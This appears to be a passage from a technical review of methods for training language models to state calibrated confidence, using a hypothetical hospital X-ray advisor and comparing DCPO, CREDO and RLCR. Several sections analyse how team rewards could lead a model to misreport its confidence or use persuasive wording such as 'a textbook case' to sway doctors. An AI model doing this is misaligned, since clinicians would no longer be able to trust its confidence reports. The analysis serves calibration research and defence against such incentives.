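DCPO calculates one set of advantages from the answer rewards and another from the confidence rewards. It then uses a mask, a list marking which tokens belong to the answer and which to the confidence report, to apply each set only to its own tokens. In the four X-ray episodes, every diagnosis is right, so the answer advantages are all zero. The confidence advantages depend only on how far each report is from its target.

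One argument for rewarding accuracy and calibration separately is that the two aims conflict, but Ma and colleagues' calculation doesn't show that a combined reward must trade accuracy for calibration. They consider an overconfident model whose more confident answers are more often right. Making right answers more likely also makes confident answers more likely, which raises average confidence when calibration requires lowering it. However, their calculation holds accuracy fixed inside the calibration term, so it leaves out the effect of higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Let p be the model's accuracy on a question, and d the difference in average confidence between its right and wrong answers. Under the same assumptions, a small step towards higher accuracy raises accuracy in proportion to p(1 − p) and average confidence in proportion to p(1 −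 p)d. Since d can't exceed 1, confidence rises no faster than accuracy and the gap doesn't widen.

The experiments also support separating the rewards. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Removing only the separation reduced accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. RLCR, which also uses a combined reward, had an accuracy of 56.5% and an ECE of 0.139 in the same study. Accuracy was therefore lower with both combined rewards, but an ECE of 0.258 is not typical of combined rewards and may come from the particular rewards combined in that test.

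Tan and colleagues note that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper score. If the hospital's model gives the same diagnosis in every episode for an image, the group's share of right answers is 0 or 1. The target t then equals y, and the penalty is the gap |c − y|, which pushes reports towards certainty. The effect is weaker but remains when a group has both right and wrong answers. Suppose u is 0.5, the group's share is 0.7 and the answer also has a 70% chance of being right. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A report of 0.85 has an expected penalty of 0.15, lower than the 0.21 for an accurate report of 0.70. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to accurate confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper score, so it does not cover this reward.

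### Reading the report from two tokens

Fan and colleagues keep DCPO's separate credit for the text but change how the model produces the figure. Their method is called CREDO, for confidence readout. Just before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. CREDO reserves two tokens, one meaning high confidence and one meaning low, and calculates stated confidence from the difference between their scores, z_H and z_L:

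c = 1/(1 + e^−(z_H − z_L)).

A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of about 0.85 gives 0.70. Nothing is sampled, so the same text always produces the same figure. A model that samples its figure might write 0.6 and 0.8 equally often when 0.7 is accurate. Its average would be right, but the spread would add 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty. Sampled figures also tend to cluster on a few round values. In mathematics, CREDO's figures allowed 372 confidence thresholds for deciding which answers to keep, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR.

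CREDO trains the confidence figure c by regression, directly reducing (c − t)², with u set to 0.5 in the target. At c = 0.9 and t = 0.7, the gradient gives the direction and size of the change to z_H − z_L. With a sampled "0.9", the reward only shows how well that figure scored, so the model has to sample other figures to find a better one. In one training run, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 in mathematics and 0.052 in code. When the researchers kept the two tokens but trained them through a reward instead, ECE was much higher, at 0.262 and 0.187.

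The squared loss doesn't push reports towards certainty, but the mixed target still biases them. With groups of eight, the best report is 56% of the way from the model's average accuracy on the question to the chance that the particular answer is right. If the model gets a question right half the time and a given answer has a 90% chance of being right, the best report is about 0.73. Fan and colleagues accept this bias in return for a less noisy target. Anyone checking such a model for leakage would need to account for the bias, because it would be present even without a team reward. CREDO also uses the stated confidence to decide how strongly the model learns from each answer, so the two parts still influence each other during training.

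### Whether separation improves calibration

Fan and colleagues also re-ran RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B, the model that Ma and colleagues used. The table shows the new results beside the earlier ones. In all three methods, the model writes its confidence as a number.

| Method | Ma and colleagues, mathematics: accuracy / ECE | Fan and colleagues, mathematics: accuracy / ECE | Fan and colleagues, code: accuracy / ECE |
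|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 57.4% / 0.372 | 70.6% / 0.199 | 58.1% / 0.182 |
| RLCR (combined reward) | 56.5% / 0.139 | 68.2% / 0.159 | 55.3% / 0.075 |
| DCPO (separate rewards) | 60.8% / 0.128 | 72.2% / 0.217 | 57.6% / 0.153 |

In the re-run, RLCR had lower calibration error (ECE) than DCPO in both subjects. The differences were much larger than the variation between each method's three training runs. DCPO's ECE in mathematics was slightly higher than plain GRPO's, though within the margin of error. Models tested on the subject they had not trained on showed the same order. On code, ECE was 0.228 for RLCR and 0.330 for DCPO. The results for resolution were mixed. DCPO separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR in mathematics (AUROC 0.848 against 0.831) but worse in code (0.776 against 0.815).

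The two studies used different test sets, prompts and lengths of training, any of which could have changed the ranking. They also share a bias. Each group promotes its own method, sets up the competing methods itself, and finds its own method best overall: RLCR for Damani and colleagues, DCPO for Ma and colleagues, CREDO for Fan and colleagues, and RL-ARC for Lee and Lee. The re-run by Fan and colleagues is probably the fairer test of RLCR against DCPO, since neither method is theirs, but it is only one re-run by one group.

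These results don't support the claim that separation improves calibration in general. They do suggest that it protects accuracy, since DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in all three comparisons, by 4.3, 4.0 and 2.3 points. But the two methods also differ in how they score confidence. RLCR uses the Brier score with the answer's own outcome, while DCPO uses the plain gap with a mixed target. A fair test of separation would train the same model on the Brier score twice, once with a shared advantage and once with separate ones. Neither the DCPO nor the CREDO comparison does this.

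### When the report changes what happens next

These experiments separate the confidence reward from a correctness reward, not from a team reward, and the correctness reward conflicts with it only mildly. An accurate confidence report already maximizes RLCR's combined reward, so separating the two can't make the optimal report more accurate, and any benefit has to come from smoother training. A team reward changes which report is optimal, so in theory there is a stronger case for separating it from the confidence reward.

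*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) is the closest work that Damani and colleagues describe. In it, one model answers and a listener judges how confident that model sounds. The answering model's reward resembles a team reward because it depends on the listener's judgement.

The hospital's developers could use the same masks to apply a correctness advantage to the diagnosis tokens, a Brier advantage to the confidence tokens and a team advantage to the guidance tokens. In the four X-ray episodes, the +1 and −1 from the team reward would then train only the advice to accept or check. The developers would also have to stop dividing the Brier advantages by the standard deviation, or train the confidence figure by regression as CREDO does. Otherwise the stated confidence could drift towards certainty even without a team reward.

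In a mathematics problem, nothing happens after the model reports its confidence. In the hospital, the doctor may respond to the report by accepting the diagnosis, ordering a scan or asking the model another question. The report can therefore change later events in the episode, which can make even the Brier score misleading. Suppose the doctor orders a CT scan whenever the report is below 0.70. The first diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, and with a scan the final diagnosis has a 95% chance. If the developers score the report against the final diagnosis, a report of 0.70 leads to no scan and an expected penalty of 0.21. A report of 0.69 leads to a scan and an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.26² ≈ 0.12. The best report is therefore 0.69 because it leads the doctor to order a scan, although it is a poor estimate of the final diagnosis's 95% chance of being right. Scoring the report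 against the diagnosis it accompanied removes this incentive.

Even with masks, the team reward can also inflate the reported confidence indirectly. The confidence a language model reports depends on the text it has already written, and the team reward may have trained some of that text. Suppose the model gives its advice before its confidence and learns to open with "a textbook case". If those words raise its reported confidence from 0.70 to 0.80, acceptance rises from 30% to 70% in the earlier example, and the team gains 0.04. The confidence tokens receive no credit for this gain, but the opening words do, so training makes those words more likely and the reported confidence stays inflated.

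*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a broader remedy for such problems. It uses a causal diagram to trace how an agent's actions affect its reward, and it marks some variables as delicate, meaning that the agent should not use them as a means to an end. Training then counts only the effects that don't pass through those variables. For the hospital, stated confidence would be the delicate variable. To evaluate a piece of advice, the developers would estimate the team reward as if the doctor had seen a reference report, such as 0.70 from a model trained on the Brier score alone. The model would then get no reward for using the words "a textbook case" to raise its stated confidence, but it would still get any reward that came from "accept" persuading the doctor directly.

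No doctor saw that combination of advice and report, so the developers have to predict how a doctor would respond. They could use a model of human behaviour like the one Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted to their participants. If that model underestimates how often doctors accept advice when the report is 0.70, the developers will misjudge which advice helped and train the guidance on that error. The team reward would still create no incentive to shift the report, as long as the reference figure comes from a model that this reward never trained.

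## How team training can move the report through shared weights

Masks control which tokens receive credit from a reward, but a language model computes all its tokens with the same weights. When training on the team reward makes the advice "accept" more likely, it changes weights that also help produce the stated confidence. That confidence can therefore change even if its tokens received no credit and the text before them stayed the same. The strict form of the proposal prevents this with a stop-gradient, so it happens only in designs that let the team reward train the backbone.

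### The size of the drift

The gradient of the report is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which stated confidence changes as that weight rises. The team reward has a gradient of its own, and a training step of size e adds e times that gradient to the weights. For a small step, the report on an image changes by about

Δc ≈ e × (gradient of c) · (gradient of the team reward),

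where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Suppose there are only two shared weights, the report's gradient is (1, 0.5) and the team reward's is (0.2, 0.6). The inner product is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. A step of size 0.01 then raises the report by 0.005, and twenty steps with nothing to correct them raise it by about 0.10, enough to turn 0.70 into 0.80. The estimate holds only while both gradients stay roughly the same.

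With masks, the team reward's gradient includes only what the guidance tokens contribute. That makes the list of weights no shorter, and the inner product is zero only if the two sets of contributions happen to cancel or never overlap. (Fan and colleagues, like many others, train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step separately. In that case the drift is the inner product of the report's gradient with the actual change in the weights.)

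The inner product can have either sign, but the confidence figure could plausibly drift in the direction that benefits the team, which is also the direction in which a combined reward would distort it. The backbone may compute how typical an image looks, and both the word "accept" and a high confidence figure may depend on that feature. If doctors check too often, the team reward strengthens "accept". One way to do that is to strengthen the shared feature, which also raises the confidence figure. If doctors are too trusting, the same mechanism lowers it. This is a guess about how the network shares its features, and developers would have to measure the effect in their own model.

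Training episodes about other images also contribute to the drift in the report on a given image. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that, for a simple linear output layer, training on one input moves the output for another by an amount that grows with the inner product of the model's internal states for the two inputs. Team training on easy pneumonia cases could therefore change the report on a hard case that resembles them.

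### Do masks stop it?

Ma and colleagues claim that their masks ensure that "gradients derived from correctness supervision do not affect confidence estimation", and the reverse. This is true of credit, but it can't be true in general of the confidence figure, because their model has one set of weights and the drift formula applies to it.

In an experiment that bears on the claim, Fan and colleagues removed CREDO's answer weighting and kept everything else. This weighting applies only to the answer tokens, and it gives an answer more weight in training when its outcome was far from the reported confidence.

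| | Mathematics, with weighting | Mathematics, without | Code, with weighting | Code, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 72.1% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| ECE | 0.094 | 0.122 | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| AUROC | 0.933 | 0.904 | 0.869 | 0.843 |
| Brier score | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.117 | 0.132 |

A change to the answer tokens alone made calibration worse in mathematics, raising ECE by 0.028, but hardly changed ECE in code. In both subjects, the reports separated right from wrong answers less well. Each column comes from a single training run. Over three runs of the full method, ECE in mathematics had a standard deviation of 0.013, so the rise is suggestive but not conclusive.

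Fan and colleagues conclude that the two parts of the output are not independent, which seems fair. But the experiment doesn't show that the confidence reports themselves changed. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.2 points, so the model was also judging different and worse answers, and ECE can rise when answers get worse even if the reports stay the same. Asking both trained models for their confidence in the same set of answers would distinguish the two explanations.

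A second experiment in the same study shows that training the report can also affect the answers. CREDO's model writes an analysis of its uncertainty after its answer. When the researchers stopped giving that analysis any credit, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 69.6% in mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.6% in code. Because the analysis comes after the answer, its text can't have influenced the answer. The effect must have come from training, either through the shared weights or through the weighting of answers, which uses the reported confidence.

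Li and colleagues provide clearer evidence that changes to shared layers can cause such side effects. They trained small transformers on synthetic sequences, then rewarded them for choosing a symbol from the right class. All symbols in a class earned the same reward, so nothing in the reward favored changing the model's preferences among them. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, those preferences changed anyway, and in some settings the model ended up choosing one symbol per class regardless of the sequence before it. This collapse occurred even with exactly calculated gradients, so sampling noise wasn't the cause. It disappeared when the researchers trained only the output layer, which places the change in the layers below.

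In 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, a similar reward instead made the existing preferences ten to twenty times stronger. With the penalty, the preferences returned to those of the original model. Fan and colleagues trained without such a penalty. The analogy with masks is imperfect because the symbols in these experiments received credit, while masked confidence tokens don't.

### When both signals train the same weights

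Suppose that the team reward and the Brier score both keep training all the weights. Let s be the inner product in the drift formula, a the weight on the Brier score, and k the inner product of the report's gradient with itself. Each step, the team reward moves the report by es and the Brier score moves it back by 2eak(c − p). The two balance when

c − p = s/(2ak).

With s = 0.2, a = 1 and k = 2, the lasting error is 0.05, so an accurate report of 0.70 becomes 0.75. That is enough to make the junior doctor accept. At a step size of 0.01, half of this error appears within about 17 steps.

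The distortion calculated earlier for a combined reward is the special case in which the team reward acts on the weights only through the reported figure. The team reward's gradient is then wV′(c) times the report's gradient, so s = wV′(c)k, and with a = 1 the error is wV′(c)/2. Masks remove this part of s but leave whatever the guidance tokens contribute.

The error lasts only as long as the team reward keeps pushing the report. A network with spare capacity may find weights that give both the best guidance and an accurate report. Then s falls to zero and the Brier score removes the error. A smaller network may have to give up some of one to get more of the other, and so may a network whose weights never settle, for instance because the doctors keep changing how they respond.

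Researchers who train one network on several tasks often check for gradient conflict, meaning that the inner product of two tasks' gradients is negative and a step that helps one task hurts the other. This check can miss the drift. The Brier objective's gradient is −2a(c − p) times the report's gradient, so its inner product with the team reward's gradient is −2a(c − p)s. When the report is accurate, this is zero however large s is, so the check finds no conflict when team training begins to move the report. Once the report is 0.05 too high, the inner product is still only −0.02 with the values above. If the report starts too low and team training pushes it up, the inner product is positive. Developers who want to know about drift should therefore measure s directly.

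Raising *a* could shrink the error, but a strong confidence signal can damage the answers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes an RLCR run in which accuracy peaked around step 400 and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. RLCR combines its rewards, so shared credit, shared weights or both may explain the drop in accuracy.

### When the report is the probability of the answer

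The answer and the reported confidence share weights most completely when developers report the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Training the answer then directly trains the reported confidence. Suppose 70% of a group of images that look alike to the model show pneumonia, and the model answers "pneumonia" with probability q and "no pneumonia" otherwise. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is the improper linear score again, and it is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the reported confidence to 100%.

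Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied this kind of confidence in three Qwen models on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. The models reason first and then write a single decision token, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the models before any reinforcement learning. Depending on the model and dataset, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses.

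To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another example that led to a different answer. The decision switched to match the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token therefore mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning and carries little information about whether that conclusion is right. These tests used the starting models, so the problem existed before reinforcement learning, which did not solve it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, GRPO lowered the smallest model's ECE from 0.299 to 0.244, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute such reductions largely to higher accuracy. They also expect reinforcement learning to push even a calibrated decision token towards certainty, in line with the calculation above, but they did not test this.

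The researchers then excluded the decision token from GRPO and trained it with a separate loss. The smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell to 0.160, with accuracy unchanged at 73.7%. We can infer little about drift through the shared weights from the remaining error, because the new loss is itself biased. It trains the model toward certainty when the answer is right and toward equal probabilities when it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question with a 70% chance of a right answer, the average target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, rather than the calibrated 0.7.

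Swapping the reasoning shows what the decision token depends on, but not whether the backbone contains other information about uncertainty that a separate confidence head could use.

### When the confidence head has its own weights

Suppose a small head computes the reported confidence c from the backbone's internal state x as c = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w·x)). The head's weights, b and w, keep training on real outcomes while the team reward changes the backbone. If team training shifts x so that c rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the head's training can lower b and bring c back to 0.70.

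The mathematics is simplest with log loss, which is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The slope of the average loss is E[c − y] with respect to b, and E[(c − y)xⱼ] with respect to the weight on feature j. At the best setting every slope is zero, so

E[c − y] = 0 and E[(c − y)xⱼ] = 0 for every j.

The first condition makes average confidence equal to accuracy. Together, the two conditions make the head's errors uncorrelated with every feature it reads. Both hold only for the kind of cases the head trains on, and they don't guarantee calibration at every value of c. With the Brier score, each error in these conditions is multiplied by c(1 − c), so the head's average error is usually small but may not be exactly zero.

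Average errors seem easy to repair in practice. An appendix to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes correcting confidence values after GRPO by fitting a rising curve that maps old values to new ones. On held-out moderation examples, this reduced the three models' expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.107–0.122 to 0.041–0.049.

But the conditions don't limit errors that correlate with a feature unavailable to the head. In the hospital example, 90% of diagnoses are right on clear images and 50% on blurred ones. If the team reward is based on work with trainees who are right only 40% of the time alone, "accept" is the best advice for both kinds of image, so the reward doesn't encourage the backbone to represent blur. If team training removes that information, the head can do no better than report 0.7 on every image. Its average error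 is then zero, but its report is 0.2 too low on clear images and 0.2 too high on blurred ones.

ECE stays at zero, but the reports have lost all resolution. The senior doctor, who is right 80% of the time on her own, would have accepted the diagnoses on clear images and checked the blurred ones, for an accuracy of 85%. Now she checks everything and gets 80%. This is leakage, because the team reward has changed the stated confidence. Further training of the head can't undo the change. The risk is greatest if the confidence score trains only the head and not the backbone.

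### Do backbones really lose such distinctions?

Reinforcement learning has long used shared layers for two outputs that need different information. Many systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward, on top of these layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the critic may become inaccurate when the actor's training dominates. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The most compact representation that still lets the actor choose correctly has two states, one for each action. Similarly, a model that only advises "accept" or "check" must represent which side of the doctor's threshold a case falls on, but it doesn't need to distinguish 0.76 from 0.99.

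Garcin and colleagues argue that one shared representation generally can't be optimal for both actor and critic. But their definition of optimal includes using as few states as possible, and real networks don't have to compress that far. In their video game experiments, actors and critics with separate networks specialized. The researchers measured how well a network's internal state links one moment to the next. Compared with a shared network, this measure was 96% lower in the actor's network and more than four times as high in the critic's.

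The results of Li and colleagues are mostly reassuring about whether specializing makes a model lose information it already had. They measured how well a linear readout could recover distinctions that the reward did not depend on. In every run without weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, the small transformers kept more than 90% of the original recoverability for distinctions that helped predict the next symbol. They kept between 57% and 100% for distinctions that did not help. Nearly complete loss required strong weight decay over 50,000 steps.

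However, the distinctions often became much fainter, with their share of the variation in the internal state falling by up to a factor of a thousand. The fainter they were, the longer a new linear head took to learn them. After a two-hundredfold drop, a new head learned no faster than on an untrained network, even though an exact fit could still recover the information almost perfectly. So a backbone can retain a distinction that a confidence head with limited training will fail to learn. The experiments used small models and artificial sequences, and the size of the effect in a medical system is unknown.

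Studies of language models trained on correctness give mixed results. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy rose throughout GRPO training while AUC steadily fell. AUC here measures how well confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separates correct answers from incorrect ones. For confidence written as a number, Ma and colleagues found that plain GRPO lowered AUROC in mathematics from 0.609 to 0.532, whereas Fan and colleagues found that AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.775.

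Ma and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict whether the GRPO model's answers were right. Its AUROC was only 0.575, and they suggest that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representation. But the classifier used statistics about the generated tokens, so it couldn't show what the internal state contained. Fan and colleagues attached a head trained on log loss at the point where the model would report its confidence. In mathematics, its AUROC was 0.902, compared with 0.820 for the written figures of a GRPO model and 0.933 for CREDO, so most of the useful information had evidently survived.

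A team reward that favours the same advice on every image depends much less on the difference between right and wrong answers than a correctness reward does, so training on it may preserve less of the information a confidence head uses.

### When the head stops training

Even if developers calibrate a confidence head and freeze its weights, training the backbone with the team reward can still change the report by changing the head's inputs. Suppose the head multiplies a single feature by 2 to get the log-odds. When the feature is 0.42, the log-odds are 0.84 and the report is 0.70. If team training raises the feature to 0.69 for the same image, the log-odds become 1.38 and the report rises to 0.80.

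If Brier training stops, nothing corrects the report, so its error grows for as long as the team reward keeps changing the relevant weights. With s = 0.2 and a step size of 0.01, the error reaches 0.10 after 50 steps, whereas continued Brier training would hold it at 0.05, as in the earlier example. A language model has the same problem if its developers finish training the confidence tokens and then train only the guidance. The mask still blocks credit from the team reward, but no training signal remains to correct the stated confidence.

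If the drift adds the same amount to the log-odds of every report, the ranking of the images stays the same and a new calibration curve can correct the reported confidence. But if it raises the reports for some images more than others, it can change the ranking, which no such curve can restore. The calibration test that the developers ran before freezing the head can't detect either kind of drift, because the backbone changed afterwards.

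## Separate heads, frozen networks and separate models

Drift through shared weights can happen only if the team reward changes weights that help produce the report. Developers can prevent this in several ways, with different trade-offs. The table lists five designs, roughly from the weakest separation to the strongest, and shows which parts of the hospital's system each training signal can change.

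| Design | Correct diagnoses train | The Brier score trains | The team reward trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head behind a stop-gradient | Backbone | Confidence head | Backbone and guidance module |
| Gradient routing (each signal has its own share of the backbone's weights) | Most of the backbone | Confidence head | A reserved part of the backbone, and the guidance module |
| Guidance module on a frozen backbone | Backbone, before freezing | Confidence head | Guidance module |
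| Separate adapters (small sets of added weights) | Backbone, before freezing | Confidence adapter and head | Guidance adapter and module |
| Separate confidence model | Advising model | Confidence model | Guidance module, and possibly the advising model |

### Stop-gradients and gradient routing

If the confidence head reads the backbone's internal state through a stop-gradient, the Brier score trains only the head. This keeps confidence training from disturbing the diagnosis and adds almost no overhead. But the team reward still reaches the backbone through the guidance module and changes the internal state that the head reads, so the reported confidence can still drift or lose resolution. To protect the reported confidence from the team reward, developers have to put the stop-gradient where the guidance module reads from the network, as in the strict form of the proposal.

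Gradient routing controls which weights each training signal may change, whereas the masks in the DCPO method select tokens. The hospital's developers could let the team reward change a tenth of the backbone's units and reserve the rest for correct diagnoses. However, the confidence head may still use the output of the units that the team reward changes. Suppose the log-odds of the report are 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the team reward can change only x₂. With x₁ = 0.42 and x₂ = 0, the report is 0.70. If team training raises x₂ to 1.1, the log-odds become 1.39 and the report rises to 0.80.

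Developers can close this path by switching off the team's units whenever they compute the report. This requires a second pass through the affected layers. The report also comes from a slightly different network than the diagnosis, so developers have to train the head on the full network's diagnoses.

### A guidance module on a frozen backbone

A simpler option is to finish training the diagnosis, then freeze the backbone and add the other two parts on top. In the pseudocode below, `step(part, loss)` changes only the parameters of `part`.

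```
# The backbone and the diagnosis layer are frozen.
x = backbone(image)
diagnosis = diagnose(x)
c = confidence_head(x)
advice = sample(guidance(x, diagnosis, stop_gradient(c)))

# Confidence: score the report against this diagnosis.
y = 1 if diagnosis is correct else 0
step(confidence_head, loss = (c - y)^2)

# Guidance: the doctor sees the diagnosis, c and the advice.
r = team_reward(final decision)
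step(guidance, loss = -(r - baseline) * log P(advice))
```

The guidance module can use c as freely as any other input. It can learn, for example, that these doctors should accept at 0.85 even though they tend not to. The stop-gradient matters if someone later combines the two losses in one update. Suppose the module writes "accept" with log-odds 10(c − 0.65), the doctor follows its advice, and accepting is worth 0.10 more than checking. Without the stop-gradient, the team reward would train the head to raise c, because a higher c makes "accept" more likely. With equal weights on the Brier score and the team reward, the head would settle at about 0.78 when the accurate report is 0.70. Separate optimizers would not prevent this, because the team reward's gradient in the combined loss would still reach the confidence head through c, and the head's optimizer would apply it.

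With the backbone frozen, training on the team reward can't change any weight that the report depends on. However, the guidance module has to work with whatever the backbone already represents. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, measured the effect of a similar restriction in web agents, which complete tasks by clicking and typing on websites. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to write each action as text. Then they froze the models and trained small heads, about 0.1% of their size, to choose the action from the internal state. On seven offline test sets, the heads alone had success rates 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points lower than the models' written actions.

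Training the heads and the model together made the heads 0.3 to 1.9 points better on those tests, but made the written actions 0.5 to 4.9 points worse. Freezing the model therefore protected its original output and made the heads only slightly worse. The two training signals interfered with each other even though they came from the same demonstrations and agreed about the right action. A team reward that disagrees with the confidence score might interfere more, but this experiment didn't measure that. It used no team reward, and the heads' "confidence" was the probability they gave to an action, which nobody had calibrated against a success rate.

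Gan and colleagues also tried using the heads' action only when this probability exceeded a threshold, and the written action otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, the combined system scored between 0.3 points below and 1.4 points above the model alone. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gained up to 3.1 points on unfamiliar websites but lost 1.0 to 1.9 points on another group of tests. A rule for when to rely on a head may therefore need adjusting for each setting, which is a reason to keep it in a part that developers can retrain without changing the confidence report.

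### What a head can read from a frozen network

A confidence head on a frozen backbone is useful only if the backbone's internal state separates right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested this in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, using a frozen language model of 2 billion parameters. Their linear head had 2,305 parameters, one for each of the 2,304 numbers in the model's final internal state, plus a constant. On 10,705 test questions, of which the model answered 81% correctly, the head's AUROC was 0.88. The AUROC was 0.80 for the average probability of the answer's tokens, 0.72 when the model judged its own answer in a separate call, and only 0.57 for the confidence it stated with its answer.

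The gap is wider among the most confident answers. For each method, Alves and Vermeersch looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of answers were right. With the head, 62.1% of all answers were above this threshold, compared with 22.7% for the next best method and none for the model's stated confidence. Of the answers below the head's threshold, which would go to human review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would spend more of their time on real errors.

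The head's raw figures were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.22 compared with 0.07 for the model's stated confidence. One reason is that training gave correct answers less weight. If developers weight the two groups so that right and wrong answers count equally overall, an answer with an 81% chance of being right gets a report of 0.50, because the weighting makes the score improper. The raw figures already contained the needed information but were on the wrong scale, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw figures to observed accuracy, reduced the ECE to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09.

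On six question sets that the head had not trained on, its average AUROC fell to 0.82, and it could pass only 20.7% of answers at the 95% standard. Almost all the original test questions came with a passage containing the answer. On 164 questions about common misconceptions, the head's AUROC was 0.62 and the model's separate judgement scored 0.66, a difference well within the margin of error. The main result might not carry over to medical diagnoses, so a hospital would need to test it first.

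Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a similar signal in two larger models that reason before answering. They fitted a linear head to the internal state just before the answer, using general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Across four sets of factual questions, the head's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. On one set outside the head's training data, the ECE was 0.529 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's stated confidence and 0.014 for the head.

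These heads mostly detect which questions a model can answer. When the Qwen model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the head ranked a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time. Counting how often the model gave each answer worked almost as well. For the X-ray model, such a head might separate clear images from blurred ones but be unable to tell which of two diagnoses of the same image is right. It would also miss confident mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where the Qwen model chose the same wrong answer in every ordering of the options that Xi and colleagues tried, the head's average confidence was 0.67.

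The weak classifier that Ma and colleagues took as a sign of distorted internal representations never saw the hidden states, and it also seems to have been poorly designed or trained. It was a three-layer network that read the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens, and its AUROC was 0.575 across five mathematics benchmarks. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the GRPO model's response gave an AUROC of 0.749 on the same benchmarks, and a well-fitted classifier with closely related inputs should come near that figure. The training target may have contributed to the weak result, because it was the average accuracy on a question, which doesn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The representations may still be somewhat distorted, but testing for this would require fitting the same kind of head to the hidden states before and after GRPO.

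### Separate adapters and separate models

If a small guidance module on a frozen backbone is too weak, developers can give each signal its own adapter. The common kind replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, and developers train only the two thin matrices B and A while W stays frozen. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, B and A have a total of 131,072 entries, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The hospital's system would run the backbone with the confidence adapter to get the 0.70 and with the guidance adapter to get "accept".

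Separate adapters keep the team reward from affecting the confidence report only if the two runs are separate too. Language models store intermediate results for text they have processed to avoid recomputing them. If the confidence run reuses results from the guidance run, the report depends on weights that the team reward trained. Processing the image and text again for each adapter prevents this.

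Gan and colleagues tried a related arrangement, taking the heads from one adapter and the written actions from another. For the 8-billion-parameter model and the looser threshold, success on the three Mind2Web test sets of website tasks was 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than with one frozen model and its heads. The two-adapter arrangement required a second adapter in memory and a second reading of the prompt whenever the heads passed a step back. The extra memory and computation may be modest for a hospital that handles one image at a time, but could be large for a service with millions of users.

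A separate confidence model shares no weights with the adviser, so the team reward can train the entire advising model without changing any parameter of the model that reports confidence. If the confidence model reads the adviser's text, changes in that text can still affect the reported confidence.

The main drawback of a separate model is that it loses access to the adviser's internal state. Alves and Vermeersch also trained separate predictors that were given only the text of the passage, question and answer. Their AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the head. At the 95% standard, they could pass between 9.0% and 22.7% of answers, depending on the classifier, but no more than 0.4% on unfamiliar question sets. These predictors used a small text encoder, and a stronger one might close some of the gap.

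Developers could instead keep a frozen copy of the original backbone, give it the X-ray and the adviser's diagnosis as input, and attach the confidence head to the copy. The head would again have a rich internal state to work from, but developers would have to store the network twice and run the copy on every case. The copy would also be assessing another model's answer, so if team training made the adviser better or worse at some kinds of image, the copy's internal state would not reflect the change. Developers could account for it only by training the head on new labelled cases.

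### Putting the head's figure into the model's own words

A language model that people use through a text interface needs to state its confidence in its own text. Xi and colleagues transferred the head's estimates into the text by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own edited responses. They sampled 20 responses to each training question, replaced each stated confidence with the head's estimate, and kept the responses whose wording still fit the new number. Then they fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of these responses.

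On three sets of factual questions outside the training data, the Qwen model's average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The same fine-tuning without the replaced figures left ECE at 0.522. Labelling each response with the model's measured accuracy on that question reduced ECE only to 0.227, even though those labels were closer to the truth. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state what its internal state already encodes, but can only memorize the rest. They say their experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it.

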